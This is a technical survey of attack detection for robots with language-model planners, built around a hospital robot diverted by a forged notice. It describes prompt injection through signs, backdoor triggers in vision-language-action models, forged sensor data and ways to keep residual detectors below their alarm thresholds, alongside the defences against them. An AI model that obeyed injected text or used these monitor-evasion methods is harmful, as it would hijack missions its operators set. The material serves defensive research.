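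The detector reached 99.0% accuracy on the water-tank data and 87.9% on ROSPaCe, where its precision and recall imply that it raised false alarms on roughly a third of normal sequences. A Gaussian mixture model trained on normal data, one of the simpler methods used for comparison, reached 94.7% accuracy only because attacks made up 94.7% of its test data. Its precision of 94.7% and recall of 100% mean that it flagged practically every sample as an attack. LODA, another simple method, is a more useful comparison. It caught 88.7% of attacks, with false alarms on about 10% of normal samples.

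*Risk-Aware Intrusion Detection via Attack Dependency Modeling in Home Robots* (Shahlaei, Hashemi and Movaghar, 2026) describes a system that splits detection between the robot and a more powerful computer in the home. The home computer uses a deep learning model to estimate how likely each type of attack is. This model includes self-attention, which can pick up relationships between events, such as a network scan followed by a break-in. The home computer then uses the estimates to weight a group of smaller models, which it sends to the robot for fast detection.

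The dataset began with about a million records of disk, memory, processor and network activity. It covers normal operation and five types of attack: overloading the robot, intercepting its traffic, guessing passwords, scanning for weaknesses and injecting malicious code (not prompt injection). Self-attention raised average accuracy on the home computer from 91.5% to 94.4%, but the results table lists identical scores for two data files, so one set is probably a copying error. On the robot, the group of models achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.9997, compared with 0.9991 without the risk weighting.

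That result is close to perfect, but it covers only the kinds of attack in the training data. Neither the home-robot dataset nor ROSPaCe includes an attack on a language model. The home-robot dataset also doesn't record where the robot went or what it was told to do.

### Comparing predicted and measured motion

Another family of detectors checks whether the robot moves as its commands say it should. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020), which covers cyber-physical systems in general, gives the basic formula:

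rₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ

Here yₖ is the sensor measurement at step k, ŷₖ is the value that a model of the machine predicts, and rₖ is the difference, called the residual. The simplest detector raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold.

A small difference that persists can be more suspicious than a single large one. Many detectors therefore keep a running total called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) defines it, starting from S₀ = 0, as:

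Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The allowance δ offsets ordinary error, so the total stays near zero during normal operation. When the total passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero.

Suppose a robot's commands should move it 0.50 metres each second, the allowance is 0.03 metres and the alarm threshold is 0.12. Normally the robot covers 0.48 metres. The difference of 0.02 is within the allowance, so the total stays at zero. Then someone interferes with the signals to the wheels, and the robot covers only 0.42 metres each second. The difference is now 0.08, which exceeds the allowance by 0.05, so the total rises to 0.05, 0.10 and then 0.15, and the alarm sounds in the third second. A simple detector with a threshold of 0.10 would not have reacted, because no single difference was that large.

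This method can catch false position readings and commands that someone alters on the way to the motors. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) applies it to vehicle navigation. The method doesn't identify the cause, and a slippery floor could produce the same numbers as an attack on the wheels. Lowering the threshold detects attacks sooner but raises more false alarms.

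An attacker who knows the detector's settings can also avoid detection. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) analyses an attacker who keeps the residual exactly at the limit, so no alarm sounds. In the example above, an error of 0.03 metres a second would leave the total at zero, but after a minute the robot would be 1.8 metres short of where it should be.

For a robot with a language-model planner, the main limitation is that the detector predicts motion from the command. If the planner has been misled, the detector predicts the motion that the wrong command should produce, and the measured motion matches that prediction.

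### What ROS 2's security features guarantee

RIPS assumes that ROS 2's security features are on and in strict mode, in which a node without valid security files can't start. Each node has a certificate signed by an authority the operator trusts, and signed files list the topics it may use. ROS 2 encrypts messages and adds a code that reveals any change in transit, so the receiver can be confident that an approved node sent the message and that nobody altered it, but not that its contents are true.

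*Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this gap can be. It assumes that the owner of a robot arm has installed a compromised third-party software package. The package changed commands and sensor reports before ROS 2 applied its protections, so ROS 2 authenticated and encrypted the false messages as usual. In all 200 runs, 100 with the security features on and 100 with them off, the attacker controlled the arm while the operator's display showed it doing its assigned task.

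The attack requires malicious code on the robot's computer, and getting it there is harder than putting a sign on a wall. But many developers install software from unofficial sources. Shen and colleagues examined 4,429 ready-made software images for ROS and found that images from outside the main verified publishers accounted for about 10% of 74.7 million downloads. The researchers do not suggest that these images are malicious.

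They also tested whether four checks on the sensor reports would expose the forgeries, with 100 attempts against each:

| Check | Forgeries missed |
|---|---|
| Are the values within the arm's normal range? | 98% |
| Do the reported speeds match the changes in position? | 100% |
| Do the joints tremble together as they do on a real arm? | 95% |
| Do the readings change over time as they do on a real arm? | 87% |

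Even if each check caught different forgeries, the four together would have caught at most 20%. The forged reports described a plausible movement, so they contained little inconsistency to detect. A residual calculated from the same reports would have the same weakness.

The researchers recommend that a secure chip at the sensor sign each measurement as it is taken, with a counter so that an attacker can't reuse old ones. This would expose any later changes that other software made to the measurements. It wouldn't help against a misleading sign placed in front of the camera, because the chip would sign the camera's real image of it. A separate, trusted camera pointed at the arm could also reveal the attack, but Shen and colleagues assumed that the checker did not have one.

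### The diverted delivery

Probably none of these checks would stop the hospital robot that reads a notice and takes package P1 to Station 103 instead of Station 101.

| Check | What it tests | Result for the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| ROS 2 security | Whether an approved node sent an unaltered message | Passes, because the usual node sent it |
| RIPS navigation rule | Whether an unauthorised node is using navigation | Passes, because no other node is involved |
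| RIPS byte search | Whether a message contains known malicious code | Passes, because the goal contains only a destination |
| Trained detectors | Whether computer and network activity resembles an attack | Probably passes, because the robot sends goals at its normal rate |
| Residual and CUSUM | Whether the robot moves as commanded | Passes, because it drives to Station 103 as told |

More sensitive settings would not solve the problem, because the ward manager's genuine notice would set off the same alarm as a malicious one.

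### What an LLM-aware detector needs

To distinguish the two notices, a detector would need evidence that these systems don't collect, starting with the user's exact instruction. Without the instruction, the detector can't identify Station 103 as a change.

The detector also needs every other input that reached the planner, along with its source. The software has to record the source when the input arrives, because it may be impossible to recover after the prompt builder merges the inputs.

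A detector can also compare the plan the model produced with the plan the robot received, since a difference would point to tampering. Nagaraja and colleagues describe an attack in which crafted errors make the planner start over repeatedly, which blocks the task and can use up the owner's credit with the cloud provider. Each plan in the loop might look normal by itself, so a history of plans is useful too.

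Comparing the plan with the instruction reveals a change but doesn't show whether the change is allowed. To determine that, the detector needs the scope of the mission and a record of who may change it.

A detector also needs a measure of how much the planner varies when nobody is attacking it. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) lists nondeterministic behaviour among the safety risks of these robots, and Huang and colleagues note that it causes failures that classical robotics did not have. If a planner chooses an unusual but harmless sequence of steps in 10% of normal runs, a detector that treats every unusual sequence as an attack will raise a false alarm in each of those runs.

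Records of normal behaviour could also help detect backdoors like the one in *Silent Sabotage*, which activates after a particular series of movements. Obidov and colleagues point out that security tools outside the robot's controller can't detect this trigger, because it exists only in the controller's memory. They propose an anomaly detector that flags improbable sequences of actions, but have not built it yet.

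Finally, the detector needs the robot's physical state, preferably from an independent sensor.

### The closest published systems

No published system appears to combine all of this evidence, but a few use parts of it.

*RIPA* (2026) describes an input filter for a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot has a language-model planner and software that turns written and spoken words into text. The filter's quick first stage sorts incoming text into clean and suspect, and a judge model, Llama 3 8B, can then examine the suspect text. In one group of tests, the filter blocked three of four rewordings of an instruction to abandon the task and go elsewhere. The first stage marked the fourth as clean, so the judge model never examined it.

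Without consulting the judge, the first stage also blocked a message that named two different zones. A rule like that might stop the malicious notice in the hospital, but it could also stop a genuine notice that mentions both stations. To tell them apart, the filter would need to check who wrote each notice as well as how it is worded.

Promptfoo's *LLM Robot JSON Backdoor*, a software vendor's summary of a research paper, describes a system in which a second language model checks whether the planner's command matches the user's original instruction before the command reaches ROS 2. This check reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack to 20% but increased the delay to between 8 and 9 seconds. A delivery robot could wait that long before setting off, but the delay is too long for a robot that has to react to people.

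This check would probably catch the diversion, because Station 103 doesn't match the nurse's instruction. It would also reject the ward manager's genuine change for the same reason, unless the second model had the mission record and the source of the notice.

RIPS has no access to the planner's inputs or the mission, but it has a tested way to respond, which the other two would need. It could also support some of the missing checks, because its rules can already pass a message to an outside program. That program could compare a destination with the mission if RIPS could read navigation goals and someone kept the mission up to date. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's runtime monitor can already intercept such goals, but its rules cover the robot's movements and not who asked for them.

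## Learning normal behaviour and flagging departures from it

Anomaly detection can work on a robot's actions as well as its network traffic. The detector learns which actions the robot normally takes and in what order, so it can catch a misled planner only if the planner does something unusual.

### Normal sequences of system calls

The approach goes back to work on ordinary computer programs. A program opens a file or starts another program by sending the operating system a request, called a system call. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) used the order of these calls to define a program's normal behaviour.

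Their detector slides a short window along a recording of normal operation and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. One of their examples is this recording, with a window that covers each call and the three after it:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Here only "read" or "getrlimit" comes straight after "open". Suppose a later run has "open" in place of the second "mmap". Four pairs of calls in that run never occur in the recording, including one "open" directly after another. A run of L calls, looking k calls ahead, contains this many pairs:

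k(L − (k + 1)/2)

With L = 8 and k = 3 there are 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4 in 18, or 22%.

The researchers tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 varied messages through it and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, about 1,500 pairs described all of this activity. Other common programs differed from sendmail's pattern in roughly 5% to 32% of pairs.

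Attacks differed much less, because most of the program still ran normally. With a window of 11, two attacks on sendmail produced mismatch rates between 1.7% and 5.3%, and a third produced only 0.3%. An attack on a printing program reached 2.2%, while a harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding the same message to each other, reached 2.3%. The method could detect unusual behaviour, but the mismatch rate didn't separate attacks from faults.

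Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because most programs have fixed code, which makes system calls at fixed places. They also expected it to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's account, since the programs would run as usual. They deliberately ignored the parameters of each call, so their detector records that a program opened a file but not which file. Later researchers showed that attackers could evade such detectors by imitating normal sequences. Others built detectors that also learn which parameter values are normal.

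### When the program is a planner

No fixed code determines the order of a language-model planner's steps. Suppose a robot has to deliver two packages and can carry both at once. It must pick up each package before releasing it, which leaves six valid orders for the four steps. With three packages there are 90 valid orders, and with four there are 2,520. A detector that memorised the sequences in a few hundred recordings would raise false alarms on many valid plans.

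Ignoring the order of steps doesn't work well either. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes an attempt at this with software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The researchers converted each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists for each plan, and ran standard anomaly detectors on the averages. The F1 score stayed below 0.70 because one bad step had little effect on the average. The backdoored robot arm that moved a knife toward a model hand would be a hard case for this method, since only the last step of its plan was wrong.

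*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the parts of the order of an agent's steps that matter. In one example, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments first extracts keywords from the patient's description, then analyses the symptoms, and then calls a tool for each relevant department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, who needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the agent can call the two departments' tools in either order.

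TraceAegis learns this from logs of normal runs in three steps:

1. It sorts the tools into levels. Keyword extraction goes on the top level, symptom analysis on the next and all the departments on the third. The method starts from the earliest position of each tool in any log and adjusts the levels until they fit all the logs. Tools on the same level can run in any order.
2. It splits each run into short chains that pass down through the levels, called execution units. The run above becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry. Reversing the two departments produces the same units.
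3. It turns the units into rules with conditions. If one log shows knee pain leading to orthopaedics and another shows arm pain leading there, a language model combines them into a rule that either symptom justifies an orthopaedic referral.

A new run then goes through two checks. The structural check looks for units that never occurred in the normal logs, such as a call to orthopaedics before anyone has extracted the symptoms. If the structure is familiar, the semantic check tests whether the conditions hold. If the agent sent a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat, the run would pass the structural check but fail the semantic one.

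The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence that made no sense for the task. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the F1 score was 0.96 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing. (These scores are from the paper's results table; its introduction has them reversed.) The published precision and recall imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% of normal clinic runs and 7% of normal purchasing runs.

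Without TraceAegis, DeepSeek-V3 found the abnormal runs with F1 scores of about 0.85 and 0.84. *TrajAD* (2026) also found that general-purpose models struggle to tell abnormal agent runs from normal ones. The levels were the most important part of TraceAegis. Removing them lowered the clinic score from 0.965 to 0.756, because the language model merged visits to unrelated departments into one muddled rule.

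The team also tested the system on a software agent in use at a technology company, where internal testers acted as the attackers. It detected 132 of 140 runs with a manipulated sequence. In one run, the attack made the agent write its report before it finished verifying its findings.

These were all office agents, whose tools return text and whose workflows have clear stages. A robot's log also contains failed grasps, second attempts and detours around people, so its normal runs would probably vary more. TraceAegis never discards a relationship it has learned, so if a successful attack were included in the recordings of normal behaviour, the attack's sequence of steps would remain acceptable until someone rebuilt the model.

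### The diverted delivery

When the wall notice diverts the hospital robot from Station 101 to Station 103, the robot still picks up a package, drives somewhere and releases it. A full log would include a second navigation goal, but planners also issue new goals for ordinary reasons, such as a blocked corridor. Whether a sequence model detects the diversion depends on what the model records about each step.

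| What the model records | The redirected run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action types | Pick up, drive, release | Passes, because every delivery looks like this |
| Action types and destinations | Pick up, drive to 103, release | Passes, because the robot often delivers to 103 |
| The order as well | Order for 101, pick up, drive to 103, release | Raises an alarm, unless normal runs include such a change |

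Adding the destination is therefore not enough by itself. It would help if the robot had never been to Station 103, or if it never went there at night and the model also recorded the time. For a familiar destination, the model has to learn how the order relates to the trip. TraceAegis could represent this as a rule that an order for Station 101 leads to a trip to Station 101. But it builds its rules from logged tool inputs and outputs, so someone would have to make sure the log includes the nurse's order.

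Studies of software agents support recording this kind of content. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on agent sessions that used the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between language models and tools. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed a tool's inputs, outputs, or both.

Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random normal session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Detectors that used only tool names, response lengths and a scrambled code for the parameters reached about 0.64. Those that used the text of the inputs and responses reached at least 0.89, and the best reached 0.975.

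These figures come from tests on tasks that were absent from the training data. When sessions from the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, even the detector without text reached 0.898, because it could recognise the task instead of the attack. A robot detector's score could be inflated in the same way if its developers tested it on missions from its training data. The results for text may also be somewhat too high, because the normal sessions came from eight language models but the attacks all targeted one, so a detector could gain accuracy by recognising that model's style.

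*Trajectory Guard* also improved detection by comparing actions with the task. After the averaging method failed, the researchers trained a model to judge whether a plan matched the user's request, and F1 rose to about 0.82. The model still worked poorly when the format of the plans changed.

*SHIELD*, a small project, applies the idea to a physical robot running ROS 2. A language model on the robot's network records the mission's parameters at the start and compares each later command with them. If a command doesn't fit, the robot either pauses until it has re-established secure communication or continues the original mission under preset settings. The researchers tested the system with attacks on the communication channel and concluded that the approach is practical, but their abstract gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

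A comparison like SHIELD's doesn't depend on who sent the command, so it could also cover goals from the robot's own planner. It would probably flag the trip to Station 103, because the mission names Station 101.

A detector trained on normal behaviour would flag the ward manager's genuine redirection as well as the attacker's. Adding genuine redirections to the training data would stop these false alarms, but the detector would then learn that a notice can change the robot's destination, and it would accept the attacker's notice too. Telling the two apart requires evidence of authority from outside the robot's behaviour, such as a signed mission.

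*Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) describes a more general form of the problem. Any definition of normal behaviour rests on assumptions about the surroundings, and robot anomaly detectors did not check whether those assumptions still held. The paper gives the example of a robot designed for flat floors that has to work on a slope. In the hospital, the assumption is that Station 101 is open. If the detector had a reliable list of closed stations, it could treat a redirection as normal on the day of the closure and as suspicious on any other day.

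### Monitors for vision-language-action models

A VLA may not produce a list of named steps for a monitor to learn from. Monitors for these models instead use the movements the model predicts, or its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers built most of these monitors to detect failures, such as a missed grasp or a dropped pot.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector based on the finding that a VLA's activations tend to enter the same region when the robot is failing, even on different tasks. A small neural network takes the activations from the model's last layer at each step and produces a failure score. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs, then tested it on tasks that were not in the training data. Across several VLAs in simulation, the better of two versions had an average AUROC of 0.78 on these tasks, compared with 0.74 for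 the best of the other methods.

SAFE is trained only on whether each run failed, so its training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even while the robot was still doing well. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) shows that this can make SAFE's alarms come too early or too late. Its own detector first learns from signs of trouble in the predicted movements, such as freezing or sudden erratic motion. People then mark the moment of failure in the runs the detector is least certain about.

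Collecting failures can be expensive and dangerous. VLA-FAIL, a detector by Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, needs no recordings of them. It combines two measurements and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. One is the Mahalanobis distance between the current activations and those from the VLA's training data:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current list of activations, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much each activation normally varies and how they vary together. A deviation of a given size counts for more in an activation that normally varies little.

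The other measurement is how consistent the model's predictions are. Many VLAs predict a short series of movements, carry out the first few, and then predict again from a new image. The unused end of the old prediction covers the same moments as the start of the new one. If the two keep disagreeing, the model probably has no stable plan. VLA-FAIL adjusts the disagreement for speed, because a small error matters more during slow, precise work. It also smooths the disagreement over time so that one change of plan doesn't raise an alarm.

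The team tested VLA-FAIL on six real-world tasks with two VLAs and scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. It scored 1.00 on a kitchen task with one VLA but only 0.63 on a task with cups with the other. Neither of its two measurements, consistency and distance, was best on every task. On a task with blocks that required precision, consistency alone scored 0.95 with one of the VLAs, distance alone scored 0.73, and the two combined scored 0.81.

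In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) presented VLA-TuG, a system designed to warn of a failure before it happens. They collected 3,180 episodes from two vision-language-action models (VLAs) and used a Gemini model to label when and how each failed run went wrong. VLA-TuG feeds activations from a middle layer of the VLA into a small network with a memory of earlier steps. For failed runs, they trained the network only on the steps before the failure, so that it would learn to recognise an approaching failure. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure and adds about 0.12 milliseconds to each step on a graphics processor.

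The researchers scored detectors by the share of failures they caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. On unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TuG scored highest in four of six settings. When the robot needed a skill absent from the training data, it scored 39.0, against 30.1 for a version of SAFE. On a real robot, the scores were 25.8 and 25.1. Raising alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20, so neither detector gave much early warning of failures on unfamiliar real-world tasks.

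*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the activations how much of the task remains and compares this with the time elapsed. If half the usual time has passed and an estimated 80% of the task remains, the robot is well behind schedule. The method learns only from successful runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on real tasks. It might also catch an attack that makes a robot stall, but it doesn't penalise a robot for being ahead of schedule.

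### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Each of these monitors produces a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from recorded runs and limits the rate of false alarms.

In its simplest form, the developer records n normal runs that the detector did not train on and notes the highest score in each. The threshold is the kth smallest of these scores, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up:

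k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 99 normal runs and a target of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new normal run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which happens at most 5% of the time. A target of 1% would require using the highest of the 99 scores as the threshold. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee 5%.

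The calculation doesn't depend on how good the detector is, so a detector that produced random numbers would meet the same false-alarm target and miss nearly all attacks. *SAFE* varies the threshold during a run because scores naturally rise and fall as a task proceeds, but the guarantee still covers only false alarms on successful runs. VLA-FAIL keeps its threshold constant because some of its tasks vary greatly in length.

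The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the recorded ones. Podolinsky and colleagues tested the simple method with several false-alarm targets in 14 experiments. On familiar tasks, the false-alarm rate met the target in 57% to 71% of experiments. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of recordings, so a particular set can produce a threshold that is too low. On unfamiliar tasks, the rate met the target in at most 21% of experiments.

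Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found in *SAFECAST* that changes such as clutter and reworded instructions can make SAFE's thresholds unreliable. They added runs with such changes to the training data and to the recordings used to set the threshold. With one VLA on a real robot, the average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54. However, failures were so common in that test that raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73.

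VLA-TuG uses a stricter method that limits false alarms and missed failures together, and gives no threshold if the recordings can't support both targets. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, depending on the target. Where it gave a threshold, both limits held on all familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of experiments and the limit on missed failures in 57% to 90%.

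In principle, a developer could use the same method to limit missed attacks by replacing the failed runs with attacked ones. But the limit would apply only to attacks similar to those in the recordings, and an attacker can choose a different kind of attack.

### Whether failure monitors catch attacks

No published work appears to test SAFE, VLA-FAIL or VLA-TuG against deliberate attacks. They might catch an attack that makes the robot clumsy, because the result would look like an ordinary failure. An attack that makes the robot carry out the wrong task smoothly is harder to detect, because the model's predicted movements would be consistent and its activations might resemble those of a successful run.

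*TMT* (2026), a study of backdoors in VLAs, provides the best evidence on similar detectors. It adapted five methods for detecting anomalies or failures and found that they were poor at distinguishing triggered backdoors from normal runs on unfamiliar tasks. One of these methods, FIPER, checks for unusual activations and uncertain movements, as VLA-FAIL does. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm on either sign, while FIPER requires both, so VLA-FAIL might catch more backdoors but also raise more false alarms.

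The researchers' own detector, also called TMT, learns two things from normal runs. It learns what the VLA's internal representation of its inputs usually looks like, and how that representation usually changes from one layer of the model to the next. They trained it on three simulated tasks and tested it on the remaining seven in the set, with these results:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Effect | Triggered runs detected | False alarms |
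|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch in the image | The task fails | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | A particular box in the scene | The robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | The word "carefully" and a red dot | The gripper opens | 73.6% | 0% |

TMT also caught every triggered run in a test on a real robot arm, with no false alarms. But it chooses which pair of layers to monitor only after confirming a backdoor incident on a familiar task. For GoBA and DropVLA, monitoring these layers caught more triggered runs on unfamiliar tasks than checking the inputs did, so detection rates may be lower the first time a backdoor appears.

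*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more specific sign. A VLA is normally more certain about some areas of an image than others, but in the backdoored models studied, the trigger made this certainty nearly uniform. The system detects the change, then covers small areas of the image until the model's activations return to normal. If covering one area works, the system fills in that area to match its surroundings and lets the robot continue. Otherwise, it falls back to a safe response. This defence reduced the success rate of the BadVLA attack from 100% to an average of 7.0% and hardly changed the robot's performance on clean images.

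The method needs no examples of the trigger, but it assumes that the trigger occupies a small part of the image. Fu and colleagues do not claim that it can restore normal behaviour if the trigger is a filter over the whole image, if the trigger is an object the robot needs for its task, or if the attacker designs the backdoor to evade the defence.

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, studied adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to confuse a vision model without tampering with its training. They found an internal feature of a VLA that is strongly active when such a patch is in view. Intervening on the model's activations only when the detector flagged a patch helped the robot complete more tasks under intermittent attacks. Intervening all the time made the robot perform much worse, so a false alarm would hurt performance here too.

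These defences need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through the cloud usually doesn't have. They also rely on the trigger or patch causing a disturbance inside the model. A notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103 may cause none, because reading notices is part of the robot's normal work. If the attacker copied the ward manager's wording and layout exactly, the forged and genuine notices would produce the same images and activations.

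## Checking that a command was authorised

A perfect forgery of the closure notice differs from the genuine one only in who requested the change, which channel they used, and whether they were entitled to request it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that a well-formed instruction can still be unauthorised.

Judging a command by its consequences doesn't establish whether it was authorised either. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, describe three signs that read "TURN RIGHT". One guides a car around a roadblock, one belongs to a car park and is irrelevant, and one sends the car off a cliff. They call a sign helpful if following it produces a plan that meets the safety constraints, and misleading if doing so departs from the user's intent or breaks a safety constraint. The notice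 that sends package P1 to Station 103 fits both definitions, because the trip is safe but the nurse didn't ask for it.

According to *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the failure occurs after the text-recognition software has correctly transcribed the words on the sign, when the model treats them as a command. Developers have tried to prevent this by adding safeguards to the planner's instructions, filtering incoming text, and checking the planner's commands before they reach the motors.

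### Telling the planner to distrust its input

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*, had GPT-4o drive a simulated robot that was looking for a red can. Each prompt contained a camera image, a picture of the laser scanner's readings, the result of the last command and a "human instruction", which carried any attack. As a defence, the researchers added a warning to the model's standing instructions that the human instruction might come from an attacker and that the model should prioritise its task if the two conflicted. The model also had to state in each answer whether it thought the instruction was an attack.

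The paper reports an overall improvement of about 30.8%. This is neither a detection rate nor a reduction in successful attacks. It is the average of two other averages:

- Attack detection improved by 37.1%, the mean of the relative gains in precision (51.9%), recall (28.1%) and F1 score (31.4%).
- Performance improved by 24.4%. To get this figure, the researchers took a 99.9% gain in a navigation score, subtracted a 2.9% rise in the amount of text processed and a 23.9% rise in response time, and divided by three.

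The formula divides each gain by the score without the defence. For attacks that subtly changed the robot's goal, the detection scores without the defence were zero, so the relative gain is undefined.

The detection rates are low. In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, the same team's 2025 paper, the planner with the defence flagged about 30% of openly malicious instructions and 32% of subtler ones. Without the defence, it flagged 25% and none, respectively. More than 90% of the defended planner's alarms were correct, but this figure is inflated because the averages gave the most weight to trials in which every instruction was an attack, so no alarm could be false. The defence also increased the response time from about 5.6 seconds to between 6.6 and 7.1 seconds. On a real robot facing the subtler attacks, the defence raised the navigation score from 0.25 to 0.32, on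 a scale where 1 means the robot completed every run.

The operator uses the same "human instruction" to change the task, and the planner has no record of who wrote it. Better detection would not fix this problem, because the planner can only compare the instruction with the task in its standing instructions. A planner that followed the warning perfectly might therefore reject the operator's own change of plan.

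Models give some weight to where text appears in a prompt, but not reliably. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) put attack text either in a simulated kitchen robot's task description or among its observations. With a plainly worded attack, GPT-4o-mini attempted 50% of the attacker's actions when the text was in the task description and 20% when it was in the observations. For three of the four more elaborate wordings, the difference in attack success was ten percentage points or less. Each combination had only five runs, so these figures are rough.

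### Screening the text before the planner reads it

A filter doesn't depend on the planner's judgement, which varies widely between models. *RIPA* tested three basic attacks on five models, with 100 runs each. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters obeyed every attack, while one with 8 billion always resisted one of the three. Across all five models, the attacks succeeded 83.5% of the time without the filter, and none of the known attack patterns succeeded with it.

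Disguised attacks succeeded more often. Across 19 wordings with 30 trials each, the robot carried out the attacker's command in 58 of 570 trials, or 10.2%. Two wordings accounted for all 58, succeeding in 30 and 28 of their 30 trials. Three more got past the filter, but the planner didn't act on them, so the filter missed 5 of the 19 wordings, or 26%. Neither percentage predicts how often a real attacker would succeed, because someone who finds a wording that works can keep using it.

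The filter raised no false alarms on 20 legitimate commands, but each named only one destination. The rule against naming two zones stopped 11 of the 14 disguised attack wordings that the filter caught. Some of those wordings were phrased as corrections from a supervisor, but the test included no genuine corrections.

A text filter also misses attacks that contain no instructions. In another *RIPA* test, forged laser-scanner readings made the planner turn or stop in all 90 attempts. The readings entered the planner's standing prompt as a description of the surroundings, and the filter didn't inspect that part. This attack requires access to an unprotected ROS 2 network.

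Removing all instructions found in images is simpler, but the robot loses useful warnings. When Chang and colleagues tried this on an image-editing agent, it ignored all the helpful instructions as well as the misleading ones. Their own defence uses a second model to judge whether each sign is helpful. If so, the system hides the user's instruction from the planner and follows the sign. A convincing forgery of the closure notice could therefore override the nurse's instruction.

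### A signed mission and a gate outside the model

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026) assumes that an attacker may control the planner completely. The planner can propose any action, but it can't grant itself permission to carry one out. The aim is to stop what Chepuri and Srivastava call safety-compliant mission hijacking, in which the robot can execute a plan and the plan passes a safety check, but at least one action falls outside the mission. Their main example is almost the same as the diverted hospital delivery.

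The operator first describes the task in ordinary words. Software, possibly with a language model's help, converts the description into a structured mission that lists:

- the robot and the person issuing the mission
- the permitted actions, objects and regions
- limits on quantities such as speed and force
- conditions that must hold before certain actions
- an expiry time and a number used only once
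- the approvals that risky actions need

If the operator says "the office" and there are two offices, the system has to ask which one. The operator then checks the structured version, and the software signs it with the operator's private key. The gate can verify this digital signature with the matching public key, and any later change to the mission makes the signature invalid.

Each piece of information that reaches the planner carries a provenance label, which records where it came from but not whether it is true. The mission's policy determines what each source can do:

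| Source | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change a mission |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted sensors | Update facts such as the robot's position |
| Camera text, nearby speech, retrieved documents | Provide observations, but not change the mission |
| Planner | Propose actions |

The rules apply to individual fields. For example, a trusted sensor may report that a corridor is blocked, but only the operator or a supervisor may change the destination, and the change needs a new signature. A prompt can mix a genuine order with text from a sign, so one trust rating for the whole prompt wouldn't work. In the kitchen study by Nagaraja and colleagues, two simulated robots shared a prompt. Attack text in the first robot's observations led the second to carry out harmful actions in all five runs, although the second robot's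 own observations were clean.

Formally, let M be the signed mission, s the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and t the time. The mission defines a set of permitted actions, Π_M(s, t), which can change as the task proceeds. An action a is authorised if and only if it belongs to this set:

Auth(M, a, s, t) = 1 ⇔ a ∈ Π_M(s, t)

To decide this, the gate runs a series of checks C₁ to Cₘ on the robot's identity, the action, the object, the place, the limits, the time, the conditions and the sources. It requires all of them to pass:

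Auth = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ

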